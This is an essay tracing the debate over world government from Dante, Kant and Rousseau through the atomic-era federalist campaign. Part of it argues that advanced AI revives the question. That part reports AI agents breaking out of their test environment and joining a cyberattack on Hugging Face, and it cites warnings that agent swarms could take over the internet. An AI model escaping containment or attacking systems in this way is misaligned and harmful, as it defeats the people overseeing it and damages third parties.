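# World government: the debate from Kant to advanced AI

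## What a world government would be, and why AI has revived the question

World government is the idea of all humankind living under one common political authority. No such authority has ever existed. The historian Derek Heater, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) draws on, found the idea in ancient Chinese, Indian and Graeco-Roman thought. In the early fourteenth century, Dante argued that a quarrel between two rulers of equal rank needs a judge above them both, and that this chain of judges can end only with a monarch of the whole world. Modern supporters have mostly abandoned the idea of a monarch. Immanuel Kant thought that reason demanded a world republic but settled for a voluntary league of free states, and most proposals since have been for federations or for stronger and more democratic global institutions.

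All of these proposals respond to the world's current division into nearly two hundred sovereign states. Sovereignty, in the form that Thomas Hobbes gave it in *Leviathan* (1651), is supreme legal and coercive authority over a particular population and territory. Relations between sovereign states are therefore anarchic, which in international relations means that there is no authority above them, not that there is disorder. Hedley Bull and other theorists of "international society" have argued since the 1970s that states still share norms and rules, and can hold one another to them. But a state that suffers an attack or a broken promise has no police to call. It can protest, retaliate or look for allies.

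Hobbes argued that individuals living without a common power would have every reason to submit to one. He did not extend the argument to states. He thought that a state protects its subjects' work and trade, so anarchy among states does not cause the misery that it causes among individuals. Leagues of states could be lawful and useful while they lasted, in his view, and nothing more was needed. Much of the later debate is about whether that is still true once there are weapons that a state cannot protect its people from.

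### From league to world state

Between today's anarchy and a single government lie several arrangements, and people who argue about "world government" often have different ones in mind.

*Global governance*, the loosest arrangement, consists of rules, treaties and agencies that handle common problems without any government above the states. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a legal scholar who favours it, describes it as "collective organization and regulation without coercion", and has in mind networks of regulators, judges and legislators who deal directly with their foreign counterparts. A *league* is a voluntary association that cannot coerce its member states, which keep their sovereignty and may leave. A *supranational body* makes decisions that bind all its member states, even those that disagree. A *world federation* would be a world government with limited, listed powers, whose member states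 kept authority over their own affairs.

Alexander Wendt, an international relations theorist, defines a *world state* as a single authority with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised force over the whole earth. On his account, it could leave culture, the economy and local politics to others. It could even let countries keep their armies, so long as a common procedure produced binding decisions on when anyone may use them. Richard Falk, who opposes world government, requires more: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, general disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. A federation that alone could authorise force would therefore meet Wendt's definition but might not meet Falk's.

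Three questions put these forms in order.

| Form | Can it bind a state without that state's consent? | Who commands armed force? | Can a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global governance | No; each state accepts each rule for itself | Each state | Yes, usually treaty by treaty |
| League | No | Each state | Yes |
| Supranational body | Yes, in the fields that its members have handed over | Normally each state | Depends on the founding treaty |
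| World federation | Yes, within its listed powers | The federation, for the purposes in its constitution | Designs differ |
| World state | Yes | The world state; others use force only with its authority | No |

The last column matters for people as well as for states. Someone who lives under a bad government today may be able to escape it by moving to another country. Political theorists call this option *exit*. It would disappear under a world state because there would be no other country to move to.

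The United Nations ranks lower on the scale than its name suggests, though not at the bottom. Under the Charter of the United Nations, all members are equally sovereign, and the organisation may intervene in a state's domestic affairs only through enforcement measures to keep the peace. The General Assembly, where each state has one vote, can mostly only make recommendations, although members must pay the share of expenses it assigns them. The Security Council has far more power. Members agree to carry out its decisions, which can include economic sanctions and, if those fall short, military action. Such a decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it, so the Council can bind almost any state except these five without its consent.

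The Security Council has no army of its own. The drafters of the Charter intended members to promise it troops and facilities through special agreements under Article 43. Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, explains that no state has ever concluded one because the permanent members could not agree. The Council has relied instead on ad hoc coalitions, so it can authorise a war but depends on states volunteering to fight it. *Withdrawal from the United Nations* (Schwelb, 1967) noted that the Charter contains no provision that prohibits, permits or regulates withdrawal, and that this gap had caused a good deal of confusion. Indonesia announced its withdrawal in January 1965 and took up its seat again in September 1966, according to the United Nations' official note *Indonesia*.

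The European Union is the clearest case of a supranational body. Ministers of its 27 member states vote on most laws by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of the states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* reports that about 80 per cent of EU legislation passes this way. Governments that lose the vote must still apply the law. Where EU law and national law conflict, national courts must follow EU law. The European Court of Justice created that rule, which no treaty contains, in *Costa v ENEL* in 1964 (the subject of *Costa and the primacy of Union law*). The judges reasoned that the member states had limited their sovereign rights, although only "within limited fields" (quoted in Civitas' *European Union Law*).

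Armed force is outside those fields. Under Article 42 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012), the Union's military missions depend on capabilities the member states provide, and starting one requires a unanimous decision. Each government also keeps a veto over most foreign policy, the admission of new members and the harmonisation of indirect taxes, according to the Council of the EU's *Unanimity*. Article 50 of the same treaty gives every state the right to withdraw, and the United Kingdom used it to leave in 2020.

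Each institution has powers the other lacks, so the two can't be neatly ranked. The UN Security Council can, on paper, order a blockade or a bombing campaign, which no majority vote in the EU can do. But the UN can't make everyday law that national courts will apply over their own parliaments' laws, as the EU can. Neither has its own army, and states have left both.

### Necessary, possible, desirable, inevitable

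The debate covers four separate questions: whether a world government is necessary, possible, desirable, or inevitable. They are easy to confuse, and a writer can answer them in almost any combination.

In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent alliance, with a congress to settle their disputes and a common army to use against any prince who defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, writing in 1756, thought the plan was perfectly rational. He wrote that if the alliance existed for a single day, it would last forever, because everyone would see what they gained from it. But he thought the princes would never agree to it, and that only a revolution could bring it about, which might do more harm at once than the alliance would prevent for ages. He also thought the alliance wasn't strictly needed, because the cure for war was to govern each society well.

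Whether a world government is *necessary* depends on its purpose. Supporters have argued that one is needed to prevent war, control weapons of mass destruction, and act on poverty, pandemics and climate change. Opponents can agree that these problems are global and still deny that solving them takes a government. Falk believes that UN reform and pressure from citizens across borders would be enough. Thomas Weiss, a scholar of the UN, finds the present voluntary arrangements so inadequate that he doubts whether the world can manage without at least partly supranational institutions.

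The *possibility* of a world government depends partly on how it could be formed. Koenig-Archibugi is one of the few political scientists who defend a world state, but even he rules out conquest in *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think* (2025). Nine powers have nuclear weapons and some 27 million people serve in military and paramilitary forces, so resistance to a union imposed by force would be insurmountable. States would therefore have to pool their sovereignty voluntarily, as the American and Australian colonies did when they federated. This would need favourable political conditions all over the world at the same time, which he concedes is unlikely.

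Most philosophers who reject world government reject it as *undesirable*. John Rawls, following Kant, expected it to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil wars as its peoples fought for autonomy. Michael Walzer fears for cultures and religions that can survive only if they remain partly separate from everyone else. Walzer's objection is partly about values. But as Koenig-Archibugi points out, the prediction that a world state would end in tyranny or civil war is a factual claim about how politics works, and the people who make it should provide evidence.

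Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable because states' struggle for recognition, together with increasingly destructive weapons, will eventually produce one. If he is right, there is no point debating whether to have a world state, and people can influence only what kind it will be. Few others think it is inevitable, and Koenig-Archibugi does not claim that a democratic world state is even probable.

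### Why AI has raised the question again

In 2025, Koenig-Archibugi listed the dangers of artificial intelligence alongside climate change, pandemics and biodiversity loss as reasons to reconsider world government. By the autumn of 2026, AI no longer seemed to be just one reason among several.

The argument uses three terms. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. President Trump has begun using the word for AI in general, and American announcements from late 2026 may use it in that broader sense. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explicitly sets that usage aside. An *intelligence explosion* is very fast progress that occurs when AI does the research that produces better AI. Research is intellectual work, so a system good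 enough to do it could help build a more capable successor, which would be better still at building the next.

People inside the industry think this may be close. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI systems could be doing AI research themselves as soon as 2027 or 2028. In November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, with the help of the company's model Claude, though nobody had yet verified the proof. These claims and forecasts come from people who know the systems well, most of whom also have a stake in them.

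Three features of AI bear on world government. The first is that the harm it does can cross borders. In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) built by OpenAI broke out of the closed environment where they were running an exercise. Together with a large collective of other agents, they mounted a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack went on for days, and according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, nobody knew of it until Hugging Face raised the alarm. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote afterwards that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. That is a guess, and the July attack did nothing on that scale. But computer networks cross borders, so a country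 that regulates its own developers strictly is still exposed to the mistakes of developers elsewhere.

Competition makes this worse, because whoever slows down loses ground. Coxon described developers who are frightened of what they are building but continue because a rival company or country would otherwise pull ahead. They might all prefer to slow down together, but each would fall behind by doing so alone. Amodei called for a slower pace that September, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind quickly agreed, but other chief executives were less supportive, and agreement in a social media post is not binding. Within one country, a government could solve the problem by imposing the same limits on every company at once. No authority can do that for both the United States and China, which is what theorists mean by anarchy. World leaders at the UN called for restraint later that month.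 In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, and asked for practical solutions. None of this shows that a world state is necessary, since a treaty with good inspectors might be enough if the states that matter signed it and stayed in.

The other worry is who ends up in charge. *AI supremacy* (2026), a December opinion piece in The Korea Times, treats AI as a third centre of power beside governments and markets. It notes that a few companies and countries hold the chips, the data and the leading models, and argues that no single corporation or state should control them alone. An intelligence explosion would make this problem much worse, because a lead of a few months could grow into an advantage that no rival could match. Whoever held that advantage might be able to dictate terms to everyone else, which would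 give the world something like a government that nobody had agreed to.

*The Politics of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that the inevitability of superintelligence is a story its builders tell, in which only they can protect humanity from what they make. This scepticism is fair, and it counts most against the fear of a single all-powerful leader, which depends on AI far beyond anything yet demonstrated. It counts less against the other two arguments, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent and the companies are already racing.

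## Kant's case for a league of free states, 1784–1797

Immanuel Kant's writings on world government between 1784 and 1797 are easiest to follow as replies to earlier arguments. The oldest of these was the case for a single ruler. Dante argued in *De Monarchia* that the proper function of humanity as a whole is to keep its entire capacity for thought in use, which requires peace, and that peace requires one monarch. According to Liberty Fund's *Dante on Monarchy*, the rest of the book argues that this office belonged by right to the Romans and came to them directly from God, not through the Church. In a passage of the *Convivio* quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dante reasoned that such a monarch would not be greedy, because a ruler who already possesses everything has nothing left to want, and so would keep the lesser kings contentedly within their borders.

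Kant thought that holding power unavoidably corrupts a person's judgement. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) he argued that human beings misuse their freedom and therefore need a master, but that the master will be another human being, who needs a master too. Dante's chain of judges ends with the emperor, but by Kant's argument the emperor would also need a master, so putting one person at the top of the world would not solve the problem.

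Hobbes had left states in the state of nature because each state shelters its subjects from the misery of lawless life. According to Kleingeld's *Kant's Theory of Peace* (2006), Kant started instead from external freedom, which is each person's freedom to act so far as it is compatible with everyone else's under a general law. Without common laws and someone to enforce them, nobody's freedom is secure, because others may violate it. Kant thought people were in fact violent, but his argument requires only that they could be. War puts even the citizens of a well-run state in this insecure position, because its outcome depends on strength rather than right. The argument for taking individuals out of the state of nature must therefore extend in some form to states.

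Kant kept more of the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for a European federation than he rejected. Saint-Pierre wanted smaller standing armies, no territorial expansion and no meddling in other states' affairs, and all of these appear in some form in Kant's proposals. Rousseau's criticism was harder for Kant to accommodate. Rousseau wrote that by forming states, people had taken precautions against private wars "only to kindle national wars a thousand times more terrible". If Rousseau was right, the state was a step backwards. In his 1784 essay, Kant tried to show that it was a stage on the way to something better.

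### From a federation with force to a league without it

In the essay, Kant argues that people's unsociable nature drives them into wars, from which states eventually learn what they could have worked out by reason at the start. They will then leave their lawless condition and enter a federation that can coerce its members. Even the smallest state will get its security from the federation's "united power" and from decisions made under common laws. In 1784 Kant treated states exactly as he treated individuals, and, like Saint-Pierre, he relied on the enlightened self-interest of rulers to bring the federation about. He also thought that no state could perfect its own constitution until states had settled their relations with one another.

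Kant was less sure by 1793, when he wrote the essay usually known as *Theory and Practice*. He repeated that constant wars must finally bring states, even against their will, into a cosmopolitan constitution, just as violence brought individuals to accept public law. But he added that such a condition might be even more dangerous to freedom than war, because it might lead to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened more than once with states that grew too large. In that case, states must settle for a federation with no single head, under a law of nations that they have agreed together.

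In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), also translated as *On Perpetual Peace*, Kant made the alternative his main proposal. The essay takes the form of a mock treaty. Among other things, its six preliminary articles forbid states to make peace with secret reservations, acquire another state by inheritance or purchase, or run up debts for foreign quarrels, and require them to gradually abolish their standing armies. Three definitive articles set out the conditions for peace. Every state must be a republic, free states must form a federation, and foreigners must have a right to hospitality.

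Kant describes a league, so the word "federation" is misleading here. Unlike a peace treaty, which ends one war, the league aims to end all wars. Its only purpose is to secure the freedom of each member. Kant expected it to grow from a centre. If a powerful and enlightened people made itself a republic, other states could attach themselves to it, and the league would spread. Kleingeld says Kant had the new French republic in mind.

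The article on republics explains why a league like this might hold. Citizens who must consent to a war will think hard before they start one, because they will do the fighting, pay the costs and inherit the debts. A ruler who owns his state gives up none of his feasts or hunts and can go to war almost for amusement. (By a republic Kant meant representative government in which the executive is separate from the legislature. He thought a monarchy could come close to this and that a direct democracy could not.)

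Later evidence partly supports Kant's claim that republics hesitate to start wars because their citizens suffer the consequences. In the 1980s, scholars pointed out that democracies had not fought one another in the previous two centuries, which renewed interest in the claim. But this finding covers only wars between democracies, while Kant's reasoning implies that republics should be reluctant to fight any state, including dictatorships.

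Kant also left a problem with the league unresolved. He mocked Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel, the great writers on the law of nations, as "tiresome comforters", because their rules could not be enforced and no state had ever given up a war because of them. His league had no means of enforcement either. He counted on republican citizens and the spirit of commerce to keep the peace in place of a common authority, and admitted that war might still break out at any time.

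The *Doctrine of Right* (1797), the first part of Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals*, gives the same answer more systematically. It calls perpetual peace "the highest political good", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* notes. It divides law into three branches: law within a state, law between states, and law between states and foreigners. Kant wrote that if any one of them is missing, the other two must finally collapse. States therefore need a union "analogous" to the one that turns a people into a state. But he again recommended a voluntary league, partly because a world state would be too large to govern effectively.

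By 1797, Kant was recommending roughly the kind of league that Hobbes had thought was enough, though Kant called it a substitute for a world republic.

### Right in theory, refused in practice

In the most disputed passage of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant argues that reason allows states only one way out of a condition that contains nothing but war. They must give up their lawless freedom, as individuals did, accept public laws that can coerce them, and form a state of peoples that grows until it includes everyone on earth. But states do not want this, because of how they understand the law of nations, and so they reject in practice what is right in theory. Kant concludes that the "positive idea of a world republic" must give way to its "negative surrogate", a lasting and expanding league that holds war back.

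In his 1793 essay, Kant attacked the saying that something may be correct in theory but of no use in practice. On the usual interpretation, he makes the same mistake in arguing for a league, because he lowers the standard when states are unwilling to meet it. Jürgen Habermas and many others have concluded that Kant's own principles required him to demand a federation with coercive powers.

The same article of the treaty contains two other relevant arguments. One is conceptual. A state consists of a superior who makes laws and a people who obey them, so many peoples inside one state would be one people, and there would be no nations left for a law of nations to govern. This shows that a world state would not be a relation between nations, but not that it would be wrong. Kant can hardly have thought it wrong, since a few pages later he writes that reason demands a state of peoples.

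Kant also argued that states may not be forced into a wider constitution. Individuals who leave the state of nature give up no law, so even a poor state is an improvement. But a people with a state already has law, and Kant held that it has "outgrown" the right of others to impose a wider constitution on it according to their own idea of what is right. Kleingeld takes the reason to be that coercion would violate the autonomy of the citizens, who make their laws together. That reason fits republics better than despotisms, where citizens don't make the laws, but Kant extended the protection to both. His fifth preliminary article forbids any state to interfere by force in another's constitution.

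Kleingeld uses the argument about force to make sense of the disputed passage. If nobody may force states into a federation, and they do not yet want to join one, a voluntary league is the only permissible way to start. The world federation remains the goal. States refuse it because they misread the law of nations as a right to stay lawless, and people can correct a misreading. This reading is more convincing than the usual interpretation because it explains why the unwillingness of states matters. It still needs an explanation of how a league turns into a federation, since Kant's remark that the league will keep expanding implies only that it will gain members.

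Other Kantians think states should go no further than a league. Ulas (2021), in *Institutionalising Kant's political philosophy*, describes Katrin Flikschuh's argument for this view. She holds that a state is a special kind of moral person whose will, unlike an individual's, is legally sovereign. Forcing a state under a higher sovereign would deny that sovereignty, and a state that joined one voluntarily would give it up. States still have duties to one another, but they must impose these duties on themselves.

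Ulas objects that everyone in this debate has considered only states. Kant's third definitive article lets a country turn a foreigner away only if it can do so without causing his death, which Ulas reads as a modest right of asylum. Someone at the border with nowhere safe to go is also a person, but he has no share in the sovereign will that decides his case, and a league has no court above that will. Kant held that if one of the three branches of law fails, the other two fail with it, so Ulas concludes that the argument from personhood favours world government after all.

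Christopher Meckstroth argues that Kant wanted only to deprive European powers of an excuse for war, not to create a right of asylum. Some of those powers claimed that peoples who refused to trade with them had done them an injury. The clearest passage on asylum concerns shipwrecked sailors and survives only in Kant's drafts. On enforcement, however, Ulas has the stronger argument. The *Doctrine of Right* treats hospitality as a branch of public law, alongside domestic and international law, and denies that anyone is safe from violence until there is a lawful public authority.

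### The argument from despotism

None of this would make a world republic a bad thing. The passage that seems to do so comes in a supplement to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, where Kant compares a world of separate states with a "universal monarchy" that has absorbed them. He fits the whole argument into one sentence. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. A world state would extend the range of government as far as it can go.
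2. As the range of government grows, its laws progressively lose their vigour.
3. Where laws lose their vigour, those in power rule by their own will, which is despotism.
4. This "soulless despotism" destroys the seed of good in the people under it.
5. Once it has done so, it breaks down into anarchy.
6. A world of separate states is better than this, even though war always threatens there.
7. Therefore separate states are better than a world state.

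"Anarchy" here means the breakdown of government, as it does in everyday use. For Kant, despotism is a way of ruling in which the ruler treats the public will as his private will. A government can therefore be despotic even if nobody in the provinces can rely on its laws, and it may still have plenty of soldiers there. Kant does not spell out the third step, and without it he can seem to fear a government both too weak to enforce its laws and strong enough to crush everybody.

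The first step is true by definition, and the third follows more or less from what Kant means by despotism. The second, fourth and fifth are empirical claims about distance, administration and how people behave under bad rule. Kant's evidence for them is thin, consisting only of his 1793 remark about states that had grown too large. He added the empirical claim that differences of language and religion keep peoples apart and would prevent a universal monarchy from forming. Habermas and Thomas Pogge object that he generalised from the limited history he knew. By contrast, his claims that states ought to leave their lawless condition, and that nobody may force them to, are claims of principle, so better roads or faster messages could not affect them.

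Kleingeld holds that Kant opposes only a world state that comes about by violence. The wording of 1795 supports her, since Kant speaks of one power outgrowing the others and absorbing them, and adds that every state would like to secure peace by ruling the whole world. Her reading also lets him condemn universal monarchy while keeping the world republic as an ideal. Arthur Ripstein takes the despotism passage as an expression of Kant's hostility to colonialism. This is the least natural of these readings, because the passage is about neighbouring states and the reason Kant gives there is the range of government. Kant did write with disgust of Europeans who treated the inhabitants of America and the Spice Islands as nothing, but he did so under the heading of hospitality.

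Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, disagrees with both and argues that the danger lies in the world state itself, however it comes about. Kant conceded that most civil societies began in violence, but he did not conclude that they were all despotisms. Whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now. "Universal monarchy" also did not have to mean rule by a king, since eighteenth-century writers used the phrase for any supreme power entitled to intervene in every state's affairs. Fang's strongest evidence is the passage of 1793, where the despotism Kant fears would come from a constitution that states enter under the pressure of war, as individuals enter a state, and not from conquest.

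Kleingeld is probably right about what Kant was attacking in 1795, but Fang is probably right that Kant's reason applies more widely. If laws weaken with distance, they weaken in a federation that its members voted to create as well as in an empire. On Fang's reading, however, Kant holds that a world republic is right in theory but undesirable in practice, which is very close to the saying he had set out to refute.

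Fang also supplies a mechanism that Kant left vague, arguing that any ruler is tempted to abuse power and is restrained by a public that discusses the laws, understands them and is ready to object. People take part partly for honour and partly because they see their own interests at stake. In a world state the government would be remote and its laws abstract, so most people would lose interest, and the ruler could ignore the few intellectuals who still criticised. Fang accepts that technology, most recently artificial intelligence, may overcome the limits of administration, but doubts that it would make people care about distant politics, and thinks rulers have more reason than their subjects to use new tools.

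This argument is better than the one about weak laws, but it is just as empirical, and its evidence is slight. Fang cites a review of research which found that people take less part in politics as communities get larger, but the research covered municipalities, which are far smaller than a world state. Fang's reply to the suggestion that people could take part locally also depends on Kant's theory of sovereignty, in which local governments have only the powers that the central government lends them. A world federation whose constitution reserved most matters to its members would not fit that theory, and its citizens could still debate schools and taxes at home.

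Fang also points out that a world state would have no rivals. Kant wrote in the 1780s that the danger of war was "the sole thing that moderates despotism", because a ruler who wants a strong state needs wealth, and wealth requires some freedom. A world ruler would not face that pressure. But in an appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant also allowed a despotic state to put off reform for as long as its neighbours might conquer it, since despotism makes it stronger against enemies. He does not settle whether the danger of war does more to restrain despotism or to prolong it.

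The remaining step, the sixth, is the judgement that separate states are better even if war is always possible. Kant presents this as a verdict of reason, but it depends on how bad war can get. He knew there was a limit, and wrote that a war of extermination would bring perpetual peace only over "the great graveyard of humanity". He therefore wanted to forbid such a war and any methods that might lead to it. He listed assassination, poisoning, breaking the terms of a surrender and inciting treason.

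## The atomic bomb and the campaign for world government, 1945–1950

When Kant weighed the danger of war against the danger of world despotism, armies fought with muskets and cannon. On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima and destroyed four square miles of the city. Three days later the philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing an article about the new weapon for a Glasgow newspaper when he learned that a second bomb had fallen on Nagasaki. "Either war or civilization must end," he concluded in the article, which the Bertrand Russell Research Centre has republished with notes.

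That October Albert Einstein joined Senator J. William Fulbright, the judge Owen Roberts and the novelist Thomas Mann in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to PeaceVoice's *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains why people took such radical ideas seriously. They expected the next major war to wipe out cities and kill millions. The last war had made ordinary politics look like a failure, and the founding of the United Nations made new institutions seem possible. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb were also campaigning to put it under international control, and the public trusted them.

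### Why sovereign states would use the bomb

Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, set out the campaign's main argument in *The Anatomy of Peace*, which appeared a few weeks before Hiroshima. He argued that tribes, towns and feudal lords had all fought one another until each group came under a common law, and then war resumed between the larger units. He concluded that wars happen wherever sovereign units of equal standing meet, whatever their economic systems or the character of their people. A treaty leaves the parties sovereign, so he expected the United Nations to fail as the League of Nations had.

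Einstein recommended the book and reached the same conclusion. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, from October 1945, he wrote that atomic energy had made an existing problem more urgent rather than creating a new one. He believed war was sure to come as long as there were sovereign nations with great power, though he did not say when. He thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, but that the survivors could rebuild civilisation. In a letter to a friend that November, Einstein (1945) acknowledged that fear of such a war might deter states, but said it might also drive them to attack first.

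The argument holds if the yearly risk of nuclear war stays above some fixed level, however low. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war is 63 per cent over a century and close to certain over five centuries. But the argument fails if the risk keeps falling fast enough. A risk that starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade gives a chance of only about 18 per cent over all future time. Neither Reves nor Einstein showed that sovereign states could not reduce the risk in this way.

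The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not prove them wrong. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the world would have had about a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. But Einstein also said there was no time for gradual steps, and the record is evidence against that degree of urgency. If the risk had been 10 per cent a year, the chance would have been about one in 5,000.

Einstein wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to pool all their military strength in a world government and entrust the secret of the bomb to it. The Soviet Union would write the first draft of the world government's constitution, to ease Soviet distrust. Smaller countries could stay out, but the new government could intervene where a minority was oppressing a majority and creating the kind of instability that leads to war. He named Spain and Argentina as countries that called for intervention.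 He admitted that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but exempted it because he didn't think this threatened peace.

In 1945, Einstein answered the objection that a world government might become a tyranny by saying that he feared this but feared another war more. Kant had weighed the same two dangers and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), Einstein wrote that no member should be allowed to secede, and he conceded, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), that this might lead to civil war. A world government could therefore end wars between states but still face a risk of nuclear war within its borders.

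Russell also wanted an international authority to control all the world's uranium and be the only body able to make atomic bombs, but he thought the idea Utopian because neither the Americans nor the Soviets would give up their weapons. In August 1945 he wrote that, as a second best, the United States could use its temporary lead to impose disarmament on everyone outside its alliance. He thought this might take one or two wars, which he expected to be short. In September he told a correspondent that preventive war was the only way to save the world but that he would never advocate it. He later called for the United States to threaten war, and someone who heard him speak remembered him arguing for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

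The military facts were against him. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946 and 13 a year later. It had little idea where the Soviet atomic facilities were, and the Red Army could probably have occupied Europe for a year or more.

### The Chicago constitution

A committee of scholars at the University of Chicago tried to work out what a world government would look like. Robert Hutchins, the head of the university, was the committee's president, and Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, an Italian writer, was its secretary. According to The Great Ideas' *The Making of World Government* (2023), they planned the committee in September 1945. One member, Rexford Tugwell, dismissed the United Nations as "simply periodic meetings among entirely sovereign nations". Time reported that Charles Lindbergh, the aviator and former isolationist, had telephoned Hutchins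 to ask what world government was, because he might support it if he knew.

*Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) proposed a Federal Republic of the World, a federation with a long list of powers. The republic could tax, issue money, regulate commerce and approve each country's migration laws. It would settle all disputes between states, have the final say on their borders, and intervene when violence inside a state threatened world peace. Its laws would bind individuals as well as governments. It would also buy out any business that had become a transnational monopoly.

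Other federalists wanted a government with only the powers needed to prevent war. The Chicago committee thought this would not work because, in the words of the preamble, peace and justice "stand or fall together".

| Body | Members | How they take office | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Convention | One delegate per million people | Direct election | Meets for 30 days every three years; elects the President, Council and Tribune |
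| Council | 99 | Election by the Convention: nine from each of nine regions, and 18 from anywhere | Makes the laws |
| President | One | Election by the Convention for a single six-year term | Heads the executive; also chief justice and chair of the Guardians |
| Grand Tribunal | 60 justices | Appointment by the President, subject to a veto by two-thirds of the Council | Judges disputes under federal law |
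| Tribune of the People | One | Second place in a vote of the Convention | Defends individuals and minorities against governments |
| Chamber of Guardians | The President and six Council members, plus a former President without a vote | The Council and the Tribunal elect the six | Controls the armed forces |
| House of Nationalities and States | Representatives of each nation and state | Left to later legislation | Advises; protects local autonomy and minorities |

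The committee used regions to offset unequal populations. India would have sent more than twice as many delegates to the Convention as the United States, but each country's region would have had nine guaranteed Council seats. Each region's delegates would nominate 27 candidates, and the whole Convention would choose nine of them, so a politician who appealed only to his own region would struggle to win a seat.

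This arrangement would have made the draft unacceptable to both superpowers. The UN Charter had just given each of them a veto, but under the draft each could count on only about nine of 99 votes. States themselves were represented only in an advisory house.

The Guardians would limit each country's own forces, and only the world government could have arms beyond that limit. Their strategic decisions would be final, and they could keep them secret. In an emergency, two-thirds of both the Council and the Tribunal could suspend freedom of speech and of the press for six months at a time. If a majority of the Chamber expected an imminent rebellion in a Guardian's region, he would lose his seat unless the other Guardians unanimously agreed to keep him.

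These powers would have alarmed Kant, and the committee clearly designed the safeguards with despotism in mind. No President could serve twice, consecutive Presidents could not come from the same region, and the Tribune could challenge the government in court. The procedure for removing a President was weaker than it looks, because it required three-quarters of the Tribunal as well as three-quarters of the Council. A President would normally appoint 24 of the Tribunal's 60 justices during his term, enough to keep him in office if they stayed loyal. The first President would appoint all 60.

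### How far the movement reached

The largest American organisation, the United World Federalists, was founded in 1947 and had nearly 50,000 members two years later. In a Gallup poll of August 1946, 54 per cent of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government that controlled the armed forces of every country, including the United States, and 24 per cent opposed it. In June 1949 members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution that would have made a world federation a fundamental objective of American foreign policy. More than a hundred eventually sponsored it, among them the future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, but Congress never adopted it.

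That support was probably weaker than it looks from the numbers, because many people apparently wanted a world authority to protect them without giving it anything. In surveys from September 1945 that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90 per cent thought that others would soon build one anyway. In October only 17 per cent wanted control through the UN Security Council, while 67 per cent liked the idea of an agreement never to use the bomb.

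The movement collapsed quickly. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began in June 1950. Most Americans saw the danger in the Soviet Union rather than in sovereignty, though by Reves's reasoning a second nuclear power should have strengthened the case for world government. Federalists now had to defend a plan to share a government with the enemy. Anti-communists attacked them as disloyal, and in 1950 the FBI opened an investigation of Einstein. Realist scholars argued that a world state would need a world community that did not exist. The Chicago committee's journal, *Common Cause*, closed in 1951, and the committee never produced a second draft of its constitution, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation.

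### An international owner for atomic energy

The American government had meanwhile proposed a supranational body for atomic energy alone. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority in Tennessee. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, was one of their consultants and drafted much of the report they finished in March.

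The consultants started from the view that inspection was not enough, because if every country could run its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out which ones were secretly making material for bombs. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own and operate the world's uranium mines, its refineries and all "dangerous" facilities, meaning those with military uses. Any country that ran such a plant itself would then be in violation, whatever it said the plant was for. Countries could still run power stations, but the Authority would supply the fuel and inspect them.

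The plan also called for the Authority to spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the agreement broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory, none would get a decisive head start. Neither side would need to trust the other completely. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union rather than on immediate punishment.

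The plan in the Acheson–Lilienthal report had one serious technical weakness. Oppenheimer hoped that suppliers could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, which would make the fuel useless for bombs and be very hard to remove. The report admitted that this was not foolproof, other scientists criticised it at once, and it never became a reliable safeguard. Without it, the line between safe and dangerous activities was much less clear than the plan required.

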